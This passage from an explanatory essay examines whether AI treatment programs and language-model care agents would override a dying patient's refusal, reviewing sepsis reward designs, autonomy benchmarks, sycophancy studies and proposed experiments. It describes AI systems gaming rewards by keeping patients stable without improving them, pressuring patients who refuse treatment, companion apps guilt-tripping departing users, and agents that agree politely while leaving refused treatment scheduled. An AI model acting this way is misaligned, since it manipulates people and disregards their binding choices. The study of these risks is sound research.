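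Jeter and colleagues also overstate their case when they suggest that the program could learn to exploit the evaluation. The developers used importance sampling only to help choose among the 500 versions of the program, not to set doses. It could have led them to choose a version that withheld treatment, but it could not have trained the program to do so.

The underlying data may be too coarse to settle the dispute. *ICU-Sepsis*, by Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, presents a public simulator built largely by the AI Clinician's method. When an agent picks doses at random in the simulator, 78% of patients survive, the same as under the doctors' estimated policy. The best possible policy saves 88%. Even the random doses are ones that doctors gave fairly often in each state, because the simulator in effect allows no others. Still, a simulator in which random dosing does as well as the doctors' estimated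 policy is weak evidence that a program treats too much or too little. Its creators say that nobody should use it to guide medical practice.

### Medical dead-ends

Another approach is to train a program to recognise when treatment can no longer save the patient. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a medical dead-end as a condition from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. They used records of 19,611 sepsis patients to train two neural networks. One receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, without discounting. It estimates the risk of death after a given treatment, assuming the best possible care afterwards. The other receives +1 when a patient recovers and estimates the chance of recovery under the same assumption.

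In theory, the first network gives every treatment at a dead-end a value of −1, because death is certain whichever one is chosen. The same estimates also limit how often a policy should choose risky treatments. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end, the policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

The networks are too imprecise to wait for an estimate of −1. The researchers instead raise a red flag when the first network's median estimate across the 25 treatments falls below −0.25, with a matching threshold for the second network. A red flag can therefore mean an estimated 25% risk of death, far below the 100% that defines a dead-end.

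They report that 2.7% of patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours earlier, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If those rates held for the whole test group of 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors, the program would flag about eight people who died and five who lived. Flags that last are much more reliable. About 33% of the patients who died kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. In the same test group, that would be about 92 people who died and 13 who lived.

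Like the risk flags at the cancer clinics, a lasting red flag could prompt staff to ask Mrs. K. what she wants. But the records count the last entry before a patient's expected death as a death, even if the patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected the equipment. The program therefore learns from a refusal as if it were a failed treatment. If patients in a certain condition often choose to stop, the program may learn that nobody can survive that condition. Fatemi and colleagues cite chart notes about moving a patient to "comfort measures only" as evidence that dead-ends exist, but those notes are consistent with either a hopeless condition or a decision to stop treatment.

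The researchers warn against using the flags alone to deny treatment. Even a perfect flag would show only whether treatment could save a patient, not whether the patient wanted it.

### Putting a price on treatment

The AI Clinician's reward includes no cost for treatment. In 2026, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, added one. Their system, medR, has a language model write the reward as computer code. In simplified form, the reward at each step is:

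R = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λC(treatment)

Φ is a health score that rises as measurements approach normal and gives less weight to old measurements. It also shrinks over time, to discourage needlessly long stays in intensive care. C measures the intensity of treatment, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for it. Φ is a potential, like those that left Mrs. K.'s choice unchanged when a developer added them to an existing reward. Here the potentials replace the survival reward, and the penalty applies to every dose, so the best choice can change.

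The researchers compared medR with other rewards on three tasks: sepsis treatment, ventilator settings and dialysis doses. In the table, a score closer to zero is better. The medR scores are for the version that used GPT-4.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilator | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Trained with medR | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

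The survival-only reward produced the lowest score of any trained policy for sepsis and ventilation. For dialysis it came very close to the best.

These scores are weak evidence that training on survival harms patients. Xu and colleagues compared the policies using a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the scores measure how well each policy fits that model's definition of good care. The doctors scored worst on all three tasks, which is a reason to question that definition. The scores are also estimates made by importance sampling.

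The doses are more relevant to overtreatment. Policies trained on human-designed rewards, including the survival-only reward, tended to recommend higher doses than medR. But medR loses points for every dose, so it would probably recommend lower doses even if the other policies were treating patients correctly.

Xu and colleagues also warn that a program rewarded for stable measurements can score well by keeping a patient stable without making them better. A daily wellbeing score creates much the same incentive. But they infer the problem from low efficiency scores and do not follow individual patients to show it.

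Penalizing treatment would not make the program respect a patient's refusal. Suppose a ventilator would improve Mrs. K.'s health score by 5 points. If the penalty is 4 points, the program recommends the ventilator even though she has refused it. If the penalty is 6, the program withholds it from her, but also from a patient with the same measurements who wants it.

The reward also depends on how survival is defined. The survival-only reward in this comparison counts patients who leave intensive care alive as survivors, so moving Mrs. K. to hospice would receive +100. Under the AI Clinician's reward, the same move would receive −100 if she died within 90 days.

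### Rewards learned from discharge notes

Doctors' notes include much that a survival count leaves out, such as what patients said they wanted. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the discharge summaries from 25,370 intensive-care stays and score each patient's course from 1 to 5. They then trained a reward function so that higher-scoring courses would usually earn higher returns.

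| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 | The patient died suddenly or early, and different care might have helped |
| 2 | The patient died after a long or expected decline |
| 3 | The patient survived with severe lasting harm, or was near death on leaving |
| 4 | The patient survived with a partial recovery |
| 5 | The patient survived with a good recovery |

Every survivor ranks above every patient who died. If Mrs. K. declines a ventilator and dies comfortably two days later, she would probably score 2. She would score 3 if staff ignored her refusal and she left hospital permanently dependent on the ventilator, so the reward would favor the outcome she refused.

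The instructions to the language model also assign a score of 3 to a move to hospice, comfort-only care, and a DNR order with a plan not to increase treatment, the same score as catastrophic brain damage. A patient who would otherwise score 4 could drop to 3 because staff had recorded her wishes. In a separate outcome measure, Tan and colleagues score discharge to hospice as 0, the same as death in hospital, and discharge home as 7.

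Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale, and the language model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another. This shows that the model applied the scale consistently, but not that patients would accept the scale.

The new reward did as well as a survival-only reward on mortality and was more strongly associated with less treatment. When doctors departed from the new program's doses by a typical amount, patients received about 61 mL more fluid per four-hour step, compared with 18 mL more for the survival-trained program. Tan and colleagues suggest that rewards based on outcomes lead to more aggressive treatment. But if a program recommends low doses, doctors who depart from it will mostly give more, so some of this difference would appear whatever the right dose was.

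Rewriting the scale so that a comfortable death after a refusal scored 5 would not be enough, because the trained reward uses only a patient's measurements and doses. The 48 measurements, which the researchers describe as the standard set for this kind of work, do not include code status or any other record of a patient's wishes. If one patient has refused a drug and another with identical measurements wants it, the program must recommend the same dose for both.

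### Code status and the vasopressin study

The same gap could distort the most prominent recent study. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 US hospitals. The program would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, while doctors started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the program's recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81).

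The article's main text does not mention code status. Between 28% and 43% of patients in the test groups died in hospital, so decisions to limit treatment were probably common. Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival, and 20 of 100 patients have asked for no further increase in treatment. None of the 20 receives the drug, and 16 die. Of the other 80, 40 receive it and 40 do not, and 16 die in each group. The death rate is 40% with the drug and 53% without it. A program trained on these records would wrongly learn that vasopressin saves lives, and would recommend it for patients who had refused any increase in treatment.

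Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but they calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it changed both the chance that treatment followed the program's rule and the chance of dying by about 46%. A decision to limit treatment could plausibly do that. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, write that the estimated benefit is larger than they would expect from randomized trials of similar drugs, which together show at most a small effect on mortality.

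The program received rewards for things other than survival. According to Murray and colleagues, it lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Twenty such reductions would offset a death, before discounting. The dose falls when a patient recovers, but also when staff withdraw the drug from someone who is dying. Murray and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a penalty for death that the smaller rewards can't outweigh. This would make the program better at pursuing survival, but it would also strengthen the incentive to treat a patient who has refused treatment.

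The program can recommend only starting vasopressin. It has no rule for reducing or stopping the drug, so it could not carry out Mrs. K.'s request to stop.

### An experiment that could settle the question

All these results are estimates from past records, in which it is hard to separate the effects of severe illness, heavy treatment and decisions to stop treatment. A better test would vary only the reward.

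Researchers could begin with a simulator like the one by Choudhary and colleagues. Its only actions are doses of fluid and vasopressor, so they would have to add ways to stop treatment, ask about a patient's wishes and arrange hospice. They would also have to give each simulated patient a comfort level and a set of wishes, assigned at random so that a refusal did not simply indicate a sicker patient.

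Researchers would then train copies of the same agent with different rewards, such as 90-day survival, survival minus a penalty for treatment, daily wellbeing, and the share of decisions that fit the patient's wishes. Every copy would have access to the patient's recorded wishes. If even the agent rewarded for following those wishes ignored refusals, the fault would probably lie in the records or the training method.

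Each test patient would go through the simulator twice, once refusing vasopressors and once accepting them, with everything else the same. Suppose the survival-trained agent gives vasopressors to 60 of 100 patients in both runs, while the agent rewarded for following patients' wishes gives them to 60 in the accepting run and two in the refusing run. The survival reward would then have caused 58 cases of overtreatment per 100 refusals. If the survival-trained agent also asked about wishes less often when a refusal was likely, that would be evidence of resistance.

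The simulator's designers would have to guess how real patients respond to questions or pressure. A hospital could check part of the result by running two versions of a program, one trained on survival and the other on patients' wishes, without showing staff the recommendations. An independent nurse would ask patients what they wanted. If 100 of 2,000 patients had refused vasopressin, a program that recommended it to 87% of patients regardless of their wishes would contradict about 87 of those refusals. The researchers would compare that number with the other version's and count how often each version recommended no treatment for someone who wanted it.

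## Whether language models act on a patient's refusal

The sepsis programs could not respect a refusal because their data did not include any. A language model can learn of Mrs. K.'s refusal of dialysis from a doctor's note or from her directly. It has also been trained on a great deal of text in which doctors, judges and ethicists accept that capable patients may refuse treatment. This is the main reason to doubt that a care agent built on such a model would behave like a survival maximiser. But a model trained on such text could still continue treatment after a patient refuses it, and most of the research covers what models recommend rather than what they do.

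*Putting AI to the Test*, an early study from the University of Miami, describes how five older models responded to a patient who refused robotic surgery, the standard treatment, even though her surgeon had lost confidence in operating without the robot. All five accepted ordinary surgery as a legitimate option, but the research team's ethicist thought the patient should have the standard treatment or move to another hospital. The models' answers were reassuring, but the patient still wanted an operation, so her refusal was much easier to accept than one that would lead to her death.

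### Acknowledging wishes without changing the advice

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) measured how much models' recommendations change with a patient's wishes. It used two short cases drawn from the notes of staff who coordinate care for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

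Each case came in 13 versions. One gave no preferences, and each of the other 12 added a statement from the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Four models answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive) and reported whether they had acknowledged the patient's values.

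Every model reported, every time, that it had taken stated values into account. This is weak evidence that they did, because the instructions told them to and gave them a yes-or-no field to fill in. The ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, which is 13 to 27% of the largest possible shift of 4 points. The article also gives a figure of 3 to 7%, but this does not match its own index.

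Statements in favor of a longer life moved the ratings by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 for statements in favor of quality of life. The models' starting ratings differed, so this gap may not reflect a bias towards survival.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Change when the patient prefers quality of life (room to fall) | Change when the patient prefers a longer life (room to rise) |
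|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 (2.5) | 0.5 (1.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 2.0 (2.0) | 1.0 (2.0) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.5 (1.0) | 2.0 (3.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.0 (1.0) | 2.0 (3.0) |

Claude and Gemini responded more to the wish for a longer life, but both already recommended conservative care, so their ratings could fall by only one point. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek responded more to the wish for quality of life. None of the four started near 5 and stayed there, as a model that maximised survival would have.

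Basu also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions. Making the model list the patient's values before it answered reduced the average shift from 17% of the maximum to 15%. Making it score each treatment against several criteria raised the shift to 23%. These tests used only one case, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that making an agent list Mrs. K.'s wishes first will make it follow them more closely.

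The study provides little evidence about refusals near death. Neither patient was dying, and the experiment used none of the end-of-life cases in Basu's collection. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested. A preference can also reasonably have a small effect, since the chemotherapy patient probably needed a primary care doctor however they felt about living longer. But if Mrs. K. refuses dialysis, a model has to drop the plan to give it, and an average shift on a five-point scale can't show whether it would.

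### How much weight models give to autonomy

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used harder cases. Its benchmark, ValuePrism, contains 50 dilemmas, each with two medically defensible options. In January 2026, twelve models each answered every case ten times. Twenty-five US physicians also answered each case once.

The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models rarely changed their answers, even on those cases. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. If physicians split 55 to 45 on a case, 100 patients who saw different physicians would hear both recommendations, but if they all asked the same model, they would probably all hear the same one. As in Basu's study, the models' explanations usually mentioned the values on both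 sides before recommending one option.

To estimate what drove the choices, physicians and a language model labelled each option by whether it promoted, violated or did not affect four values: autonomy (A), benefit to the patient (B), avoiding harm (N) and justice (J). The researchers then fitted this formula to each model's answers:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

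An option scores 1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 for one it leaves unaffected. Each Δ is option 1's score on a value minus option 2's, and each w is the weight the model appears to give that value. The researchers convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The physicians as a group gave autonomy 44% of the weight. Every model gave it less, from 31% for Gemini 3 Pro to 6% for GPT-5.2, and six of the 12 models gave it a smaller share than any individual physician did. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave it 12% when the researchers tested it in July 2026.

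The conversion into shares magnifies the differences, so the last column converts the shares back into predicted choices. It covers a case where one option follows a patient's wishes at the expense of their medical benefit, the other does the opposite, and the two don't differ on harm or justice. The column shows how often the formula predicts that each decision-maker would follow the patient's wishes.

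| Who decides | Share of weight on autonomy | Predicted to follow the patient's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians as a group | 44% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 48% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 22% |

On this measure three of the models are close to the physicians, while the two OpenAI models would override the patient much more often. These predictions are rough. When other physicians relabelled the options, the value with the most weight changed for half of the 12 models, although the models furthest from the physicians mostly stayed the same.

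Giving little weight to autonomy could lead to less treatment as well as more. In one of the cases, a very premature baby is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, but several clinicians think it has become disproportionate. The choice is between inserting a new line to continue intensive care and removing the breathing tube. Here, respecting the family's wishes means treating the baby, so a model that gave those wishes little weight might stop too soon.

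Mrs. K.'s refusal would probably not have qualified for the benchmark. Reviewers rejected cases that a patient's capacity or a surrogate's authority would settle, and hers is one, because the law lets her refuse. A model could follow every plain refusal and still score low on autonomy in cases where the answer is unclear.

In another experiment, closer to this question, the researchers reversed the phrases in each case that expressed a value, for example by making a patient who preferred one treatment prefer the other. Three models then departed from their usual recommendation in 23% of trials, compared with 3% when the case was unchanged and less than 9% after simple rewording. The reversals therefore had an effect, but the models mostly kept to their original advice. Some of the reversed phrases were about harm or fairness instead of the patient's wishes, and the rest of the case could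 still have justified the same answer. A better test for this purpose would reverse only a clear refusal.

The models' answers may also depend on who appears to be making the decision. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models favor autonomy when the decision is presented as the patient's, but favor the patient's welfare when it is presented as the clinicians'. Chandak and colleagues told the models to answer as an experienced physician, which might have led them to give autonomy less weight. A hospital could unintentionally cause the same effect by giving its care agent a similar role.

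### Consistency over many decisions

Other research found models much less consistent. Susan Landon and three colleagues (2025) wrote four short questions about difficult decisions in hospital care and asked six models each one five times. Some models changed their recommendation in two of the five runs. In a summary for Penn LDI, the researchers said they had expected recommendations to differ between models, but were more surprised that the same model's recommendation could change from one run to the next.

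The difference from ValuePrism may come from the questions. Chandak and colleagues always offered two options, and the models stayed consistent even when the instructions no longer required them to choose. Doctors who use models often ask open questions, which leave more room for the answers to vary. The two studies also tested different models.

Even slight inconsistency is a problem for a care agent because it makes the same decision repeatedly. Suppose an agent reviews Mrs. K.'s care once a day and follows her refusal of dialysis 95% of the time. If its daily decisions were independent, the chance that it would schedule dialysis at least once in 20 days would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. She could therefore end up on dialysis even if the agent had no bias towards survival. Making a confirmed refusal a limit, as in the design described earlier, would largely prevent this, because the agent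 would not make that decision again each day.

### Giving in to whoever is asking

Current models seem to give in to users too easily. This is nearly the opposite of the problem expected from a survival maximiser, which should be hard to talk out of treatment. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases based on clinical guidelines and reference works, divided equally between older adults, children and animals. A language model played the user, who was the patient's adult child, parent or owner. In some versions the user asked for care that was inferior under the guidelines, and kept asking for up to five turns.

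In cases that it handled properly when nobody pushed, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice 7% of the time in its first reply to a user who wanted the inferior option. This rose to 42% after one more message from the user and 70% by the fifth turn. When users asked follow-up questions without pressing for anything, the figure reached only about 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to 34% of users by the fifth turn, but to 65% of those who also stressed practical difficulties. Another language model judged the replies, and two medical trainees who checked a sample also found more failures when the user wanted the inferior option.

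In 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers compared the same request made by the patient and by an adult child. The effect was about the same overall. The models often gave the adult child advice without asking what the patient wanted.

This could help or harm Mrs. K. If she tells the agent she doesn't want dialysis, it will probably go along with her. If her son arrives the next day and argues for dialysis, it may go along with him too. That would be overtreatment, even though nobody had rewarded the agent for keeping her alive. If a family wanted less treatment than the patient did, the same weakness would lead to undertreatment.

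Training agents to hold firm in conversations like these is the obvious remedy, but it might also teach them to hold firm against Mrs. K. Mishra and colleagues count a reply as a failure if it puts the patient at a meaningful clinical disadvantage. That is sensible for most of their cases, but a patient can legally choose such a disadvantage. The training would therefore have to include patients whose refusals are bad for their health but still binding.

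### Model-written advice on resuscitation

*Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether model-written advice affects real patients differently from a doctor's. The trial enrolled 189 people with advanced cancer in an emergency department. Each read advice written by a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek, and the researchers measured how much their scores on a scale of care preferences changed afterwards.

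The changes were similar in all three groups. Compared with the clinician's advice, the average change differed by −0.1 points for DeepSeek (95% confidence interval −0.75 to 0.56) and by 0.35 points for ChatGPT (−0.24 to 0.94). The researchers had set a shortfall of 1.7 points as the threshold for judging a model less effective than the clinician, and neither model came close to it. Yu and colleagues also report higher patient satisfaction with the models, but their figures show no significant difference.

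The trial shows no sign that patients who read these models' advice moved further toward resuscitation than patients who read the clinician's, as they should have if the models had a strong tendency to argue for it. However, similar averages can hide opposite effects on different patients, and a clinician's advice is not a neutral standard. The trial also treats a change in preferences as the goal, but good advice need not change the preferences of a patient who already knows what she wants.

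The advice came from general-purpose models, and patients read it as text. A care agent trained to prolong life could answer objections and raise the subject again the next day.

### Agents that learn from patients who resist

Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, come closer to that situation than the other studies do. They started with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and used reinforcement learning to train it on text consultations with simulated patients, also played by a language model. A consultation could run to 60 messages, after which the agent submitted a diagnosis, a plan and notes. Other language models graded the result. The reward was:

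reward = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 style) − penalties

Each grade runs from 0 to 1, so the agent can earn at most 3 points, and penalties can take away up to 3. The formula has no term for survival, and the simulator doesn't model what a treatment does to the patient's body, so the agent can't earn more by keeping anyone alive. This clinical agent was therefore trained by reward without the incentive that worries people in Mrs. K.'s case.

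Some simulated patients do resist, though. In one group of cases, the patient has an emergency but plays down the symptoms and argues against going to hospital. At the highest difficulty, the patient does this over several turns, and the agent has to keep probing. Another group is about respecting a patient's beliefs. After training, the agent missed 31% fewer warning signs in the difficult cases, and clinicians preferred it to the original model in 87.6% of 97 comparisons.

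Persistence could save a man who thinks his heart attack is indigestion, but it would be pressure on Mrs. K., who understands her illness. The reward could make it hard for an agent to learn the difference, because perfect communication earns a third of a point, while a single critical failure loses between 1 and 3 points. If the graders counted a patient staying home as a critical failure, the agent would gain by pushing hard, even if the patient felt bullied. The overall scores don't show whether the agent learned to stop when a patient understood the danger and still said no.

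Companion apps, which people use for conversation and company, offer a distant comparison. Their makers benefit when users stay longer, and a goodbye ends the session much as a patient's refusal can stop a care agent from earning more reward. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps. The apps responded to more than a third of them with emotional pressure, such as making users feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, these replies increased users' activity in the app after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly by making them curious or angry.

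The study shows that a language model can pressure someone to stay as they try to leave a chat, and that the pressure can work. It doesn't show whether the apps learned this from a reward or their makers wrote it into the instructions. Staying in a chat for a few more minutes is also a far smaller concession than accepting a ventilator.

### A test with and without the survival incentive

The dosing experiment proposed earlier could show whether a survival reward makes a program ignore a recorded refusal. Testing whether that reward makes a language model argue with a patient requires conversation, and the simulator built by Liévin and colleagues would be a good starting point. Researchers would need to add a simulated body that responds to treatment, so that dialysis or a ventilator could lengthen the patient's life. They would also have to let the agent schedule and stop treatments, change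 code status, arrange hospice and call a clinician.

Researchers would then train three copies of the same model. The first would receive only grades for its consultations. The second would also receive a wellbeing score for each day the patient lived, and its treatments could change how long that was. The third would receive the same grades and daily scores, but the simulator would fix each patient's length of life in advance, regardless of treatment. Any difference between the second and third copies should then come from the chance to get a higher total score by prolonging life. Without the third copy, researchers couldn't separate this effect from the effect of rewarding wellbeing at all.

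All three copies would face the same patients, including some who refuse a ventilator and some who ask for a DNR order. An agent should be allowed to check once that the patient understands the consequences. If it argued for treatment after that, the researchers would count that as pressure. They would also check the agent's actions, since an agent could agree politely but leave the treatment on the schedule. The table shows invented results for 100 patients of each kind.

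| Training | Pressed after refusing a ventilator | Pressed after asking for a DNR order |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation grades only | 10 | 10 |
| Grades and daily wellbeing, length of life fixed in advance | 12 | 11 |
| Grades and daily wellbeing, treatment can prolong life | 35 | 12 |

This pattern would be strong evidence for the reward calculation behind the fear of overtreatment. Such an agent loses far more reward when a patient declines a ventilator than when a patient has a DNR order, so the incentive should produce much more pressure over ventilators. If the copy that could prolong life pressed about 35 patients in both columns, it would more likely have learned to be pushy in general. If all three copies did so, the cause would probably lie in the original model, for example in training meant to prevent suicide.

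With 100 patients, the gap between 12 and 35 has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Confirming the smaller gap, between 10 and 12, would take nearly 4,000 patients per copy. Researchers should also repeat the training several times from different random starting points, because a single run might happen to produce an unusually pushy agent.

Researchers would need to include patients who want every treatment, and count how often each copy of the agent discouraged them. Otherwise an agent that talked everyone into hospice would get a perfect score. Some patients should also have a relative who disagrees with them, to test whether the agent follows the patient or the last person who spoke.

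The simulated patients are the weakest part of the design. A language model playing Mrs. K. might give in after one argument, as models often do, and an agent trained with it would learn that arguing works. In the final test, actors could play some of the patients, with instructions on what would and would not change their minds. If the copies still behaved alike, researchers could train them for longer and test again, since an agent needs experience with enough patients who die early to learn that refusals lower its score.

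## How clinicians decide whether to accept a refusal

A careful doctor who heard Mrs. K. refuse dialysis would ask her questions before accepting the refusal, because Mrs. K. might misunderstand what dialysis involves, be depressed, or be exhausted after a bad night. An agent trying to wear her down might begin with the same questions. To tell the two apart, we need to know what good clinicians ask and when they stop.

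### The conversation, step by step

Many palliative care teams use a one-page script, Ariadne Labs' *Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2017), written at a research centre in Boston.

The doctor starts by asking Mrs. K. whether she is willing to talk about what lies ahead. She can say no. *‘It’s given us the opportunity’* describes an English programme in which patients could turn down the invitation, and those who accepted were due a 30-minute appointment. The doctor then asks what she understands about her illness and how much she wants to know. If she knows that her heart is worn out but thinks dialysis would cure her kidneys, the doctor can correct that mistake before she decides anything.

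Next, the doctor gives the prognosis as a hope or wish followed by a worry, with a range such as "weeks to months". The doctor then asks Mrs. K. about her goals, her fears, what gives her strength, which abilities she can't imagine living without, how much she would go through for more time, and how much her family knows. She says she wants to see her son, is afraid of suffocating, and would put up with a few more days in intensive care but not dialysis.

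The doctor makes a recommendation only at this point. Following the script, the doctor repeats what matters to the patient and then says "I recommend". In this case, the recommendation might be no dialysis, the heart drug until her son arrives, medicine for her breathlessness, and then hospice at home. The doctor asks what she thinks of the plan, promises to keep helping, records the conversation and tells her other clinicians.

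The doctor raises a DNR order after all this. The Serious Illness Care Program's *Reference Guide for Clinicians*, which accompanies the script, advises doctors never to discuss code status before prognosis and goals. The doctor asks what Mrs. K. has heard about CPR, explains what it involves and how often it works, makes a recommendation and checks that she agrees. The doctor should also discuss her defibrillator at this point. Rachelle Bernacki, a palliative care doctor who led a trial of the script, says in the GeriPal podcast episode *Should we shift from advance care planning to serious illness communication* that colleagues often call in palliative staff to get a DNR order or a hospice referral. In her experience, that outcome often follows if the steps happen in order, but some useful conversations end without a decision.

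The reference guide is less neutral than the script. It has a page on patients who are reluctant to stop treatment but none on patients who refuse treatment their doctors recommend. If a patient insists on beating the illness, it advises the clinician to "persist in exploring end-of-life issues". An agent that learned from the guide might therefore question patients who want treatment more closely than those who refuse it, as critics of undertreatment fear.

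Its figures are also old. It puts survival to discharge after CPR in hospital at 11 to 17% and says this hasn't changed in 40 years. Girotra and colleagues (2012) found that in a large group of American hospitals, adjusted survival rose from 13.7% in 2000 to 22.3% in 2009. A patient who heard the older figure from an agent would think CPR less effective than the evidence suggests.

### What trials of these conversations found

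Bernacki's trial tested the script together with clinician training in 278 patients with advanced cancer. According to The Hospitalist's *Outcomes aside, patients deserve the conversation*, the trial found no significant difference in whether care matched what patients wanted (goal-concordant care) or in how peaceful they were near the end of life, but anxiety and depression fell. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference in the main outcomes.

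Paladino and colleagues (2019) found that the conversations happened earlier in the intervention group. Among patients who died, 96% of that group had a recorded conversation, a median of 143 days before death, compared with 79% and 71 days in the control group. *Patient and clinician experience of a serious illness conversation guide in oncology* surveyed patients from the same trial and found that 79% considered the conversation worthwhile and 56% felt closer to their clinician.

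In a smaller trial, *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, nurses led the conversation with seriously ill patients. Among 141 patients, this did not significantly increase engagement in planning, though clinicians later recorded more conversations.

*Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care* (2025) reports the most awkward result, from a trial of nearly 65,000 people aged 65 and over at 51 American primary care practices. Some practices sent patients a letter and an advance directive form and offered them a trained facilitator. At those practices, 12.0% of patients recorded new wishes, compared with 6.6% at the others. But among the 1,498 seriously ill patients in Maryland who died, 28.8% of those at the practices that promoted planning received potentially burdensome treatment, compared with 20.9% at the others.

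It is unclear why patients in those practices received more potentially burdensome treatment. Only 1,181 of the 22,949 patients, about 5%, had a conversation with a facilitator, so the trial mostly tested letters and forms. The researchers classified the treatment as potentially burdensome, but some patients may have wanted it. Still, an agent rewarded for completed forms would have scored well in this trial while its patients received more of the treatment that the forms are often meant to prevent.

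### The dispute over advance care planning

Results like these had already divided researchers. Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, argued that planning ahead does not improve care near death. They cited a review of 80 earlier reviews, as well as five large trials, one of them in heart failure, with about 15,000 participants in total. None of the trials found a meaningful difference in patients' quality of life, their use of health care or how well their care matched their goals.

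They argue that advance care planning has to succeed at eight steps. Patients must know what they would want in an imagined future, and clinicians must help them express it. Someone must record it. A directive or surrogate must be available when the patient can no longer decide, and the surrogate must choose as the patient would have. Clinicians must read the document, staff must honour it, and the health system must pay for the care the document calls for. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would work only 43% of the time.

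Morrison and colleagues would rather people named a surrogate in advance and put effort into decisions as they arise. They also warn that a written directive can discourage staff from talking to the patient, as happened in some overwhelmed hospitals during the pandemic.

Bernacki replies on the podcast that some of the five trials had trouble delivering the planning as intended, and that one was designed to improve documentation, which it did. Rebecca Sudore, who co-wrote another review that Morrison and colleagues cite, thinks they mischaracterized that review. Sudore and other trial researchers also dispute the goal, saying that planning should prepare people to communicate and make decisions (UCSF's *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint*), a different aim from fixing their choices in advance.

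Randall Curtis, a palliative care researcher who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, saw merit on both sides of the debate over advance care planning. He told Silver Century's *Top experts question the value of advance care planning* (2022) that he had made few specific decisions, but that he found comfort in the discussions and felt readier to decide later. A trial that measured only whether treatment matched the wishes recorded on a form would miss these benefits.

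The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since both want good conversations when a real decision has to be made. A care agent would be present at that point and could start the conversation from a form completed, say, three years earlier.

### Testing capacity

Before accepting a refusal, a doctor checks whether the patient has the capacity to decide. Clinicians in the United States still assess four abilities that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso described in 1988. The English test is similar, but it covers whether the patient can retain the relevant information and "use or weigh" it, and a finding of incapacity requires an impairment of the mind or brain.

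| Ability | What the doctor might ask Mrs. K. | An answer that would raise doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What would dialysis do, and what happens without it? | She can't repeat either after two explanations |
| Appreciation | Do you think this will happen to you? | She agrees that people die of kidney failure but believes hers work normally |
| Reasoning | How did you decide? | Her reasons have no connection to her choice |
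| Expressing a choice | What would you like us to do? | Her answer changes every few minutes |

The criteria in the table don't include whether the choice is sensible. Mrs. K. passes if she can say that dialysis might give her some weeks, that she will probably die sooner without it, and that she would rather spend the time at home. If disagreeing with the doctor were evidence of incapacity, patients could refuse only treatments that no doctor had recommended. An unusual choice can be a reason to assess a patient's capacity, but clinicians can't conclude from it that the patient lacks capacity.

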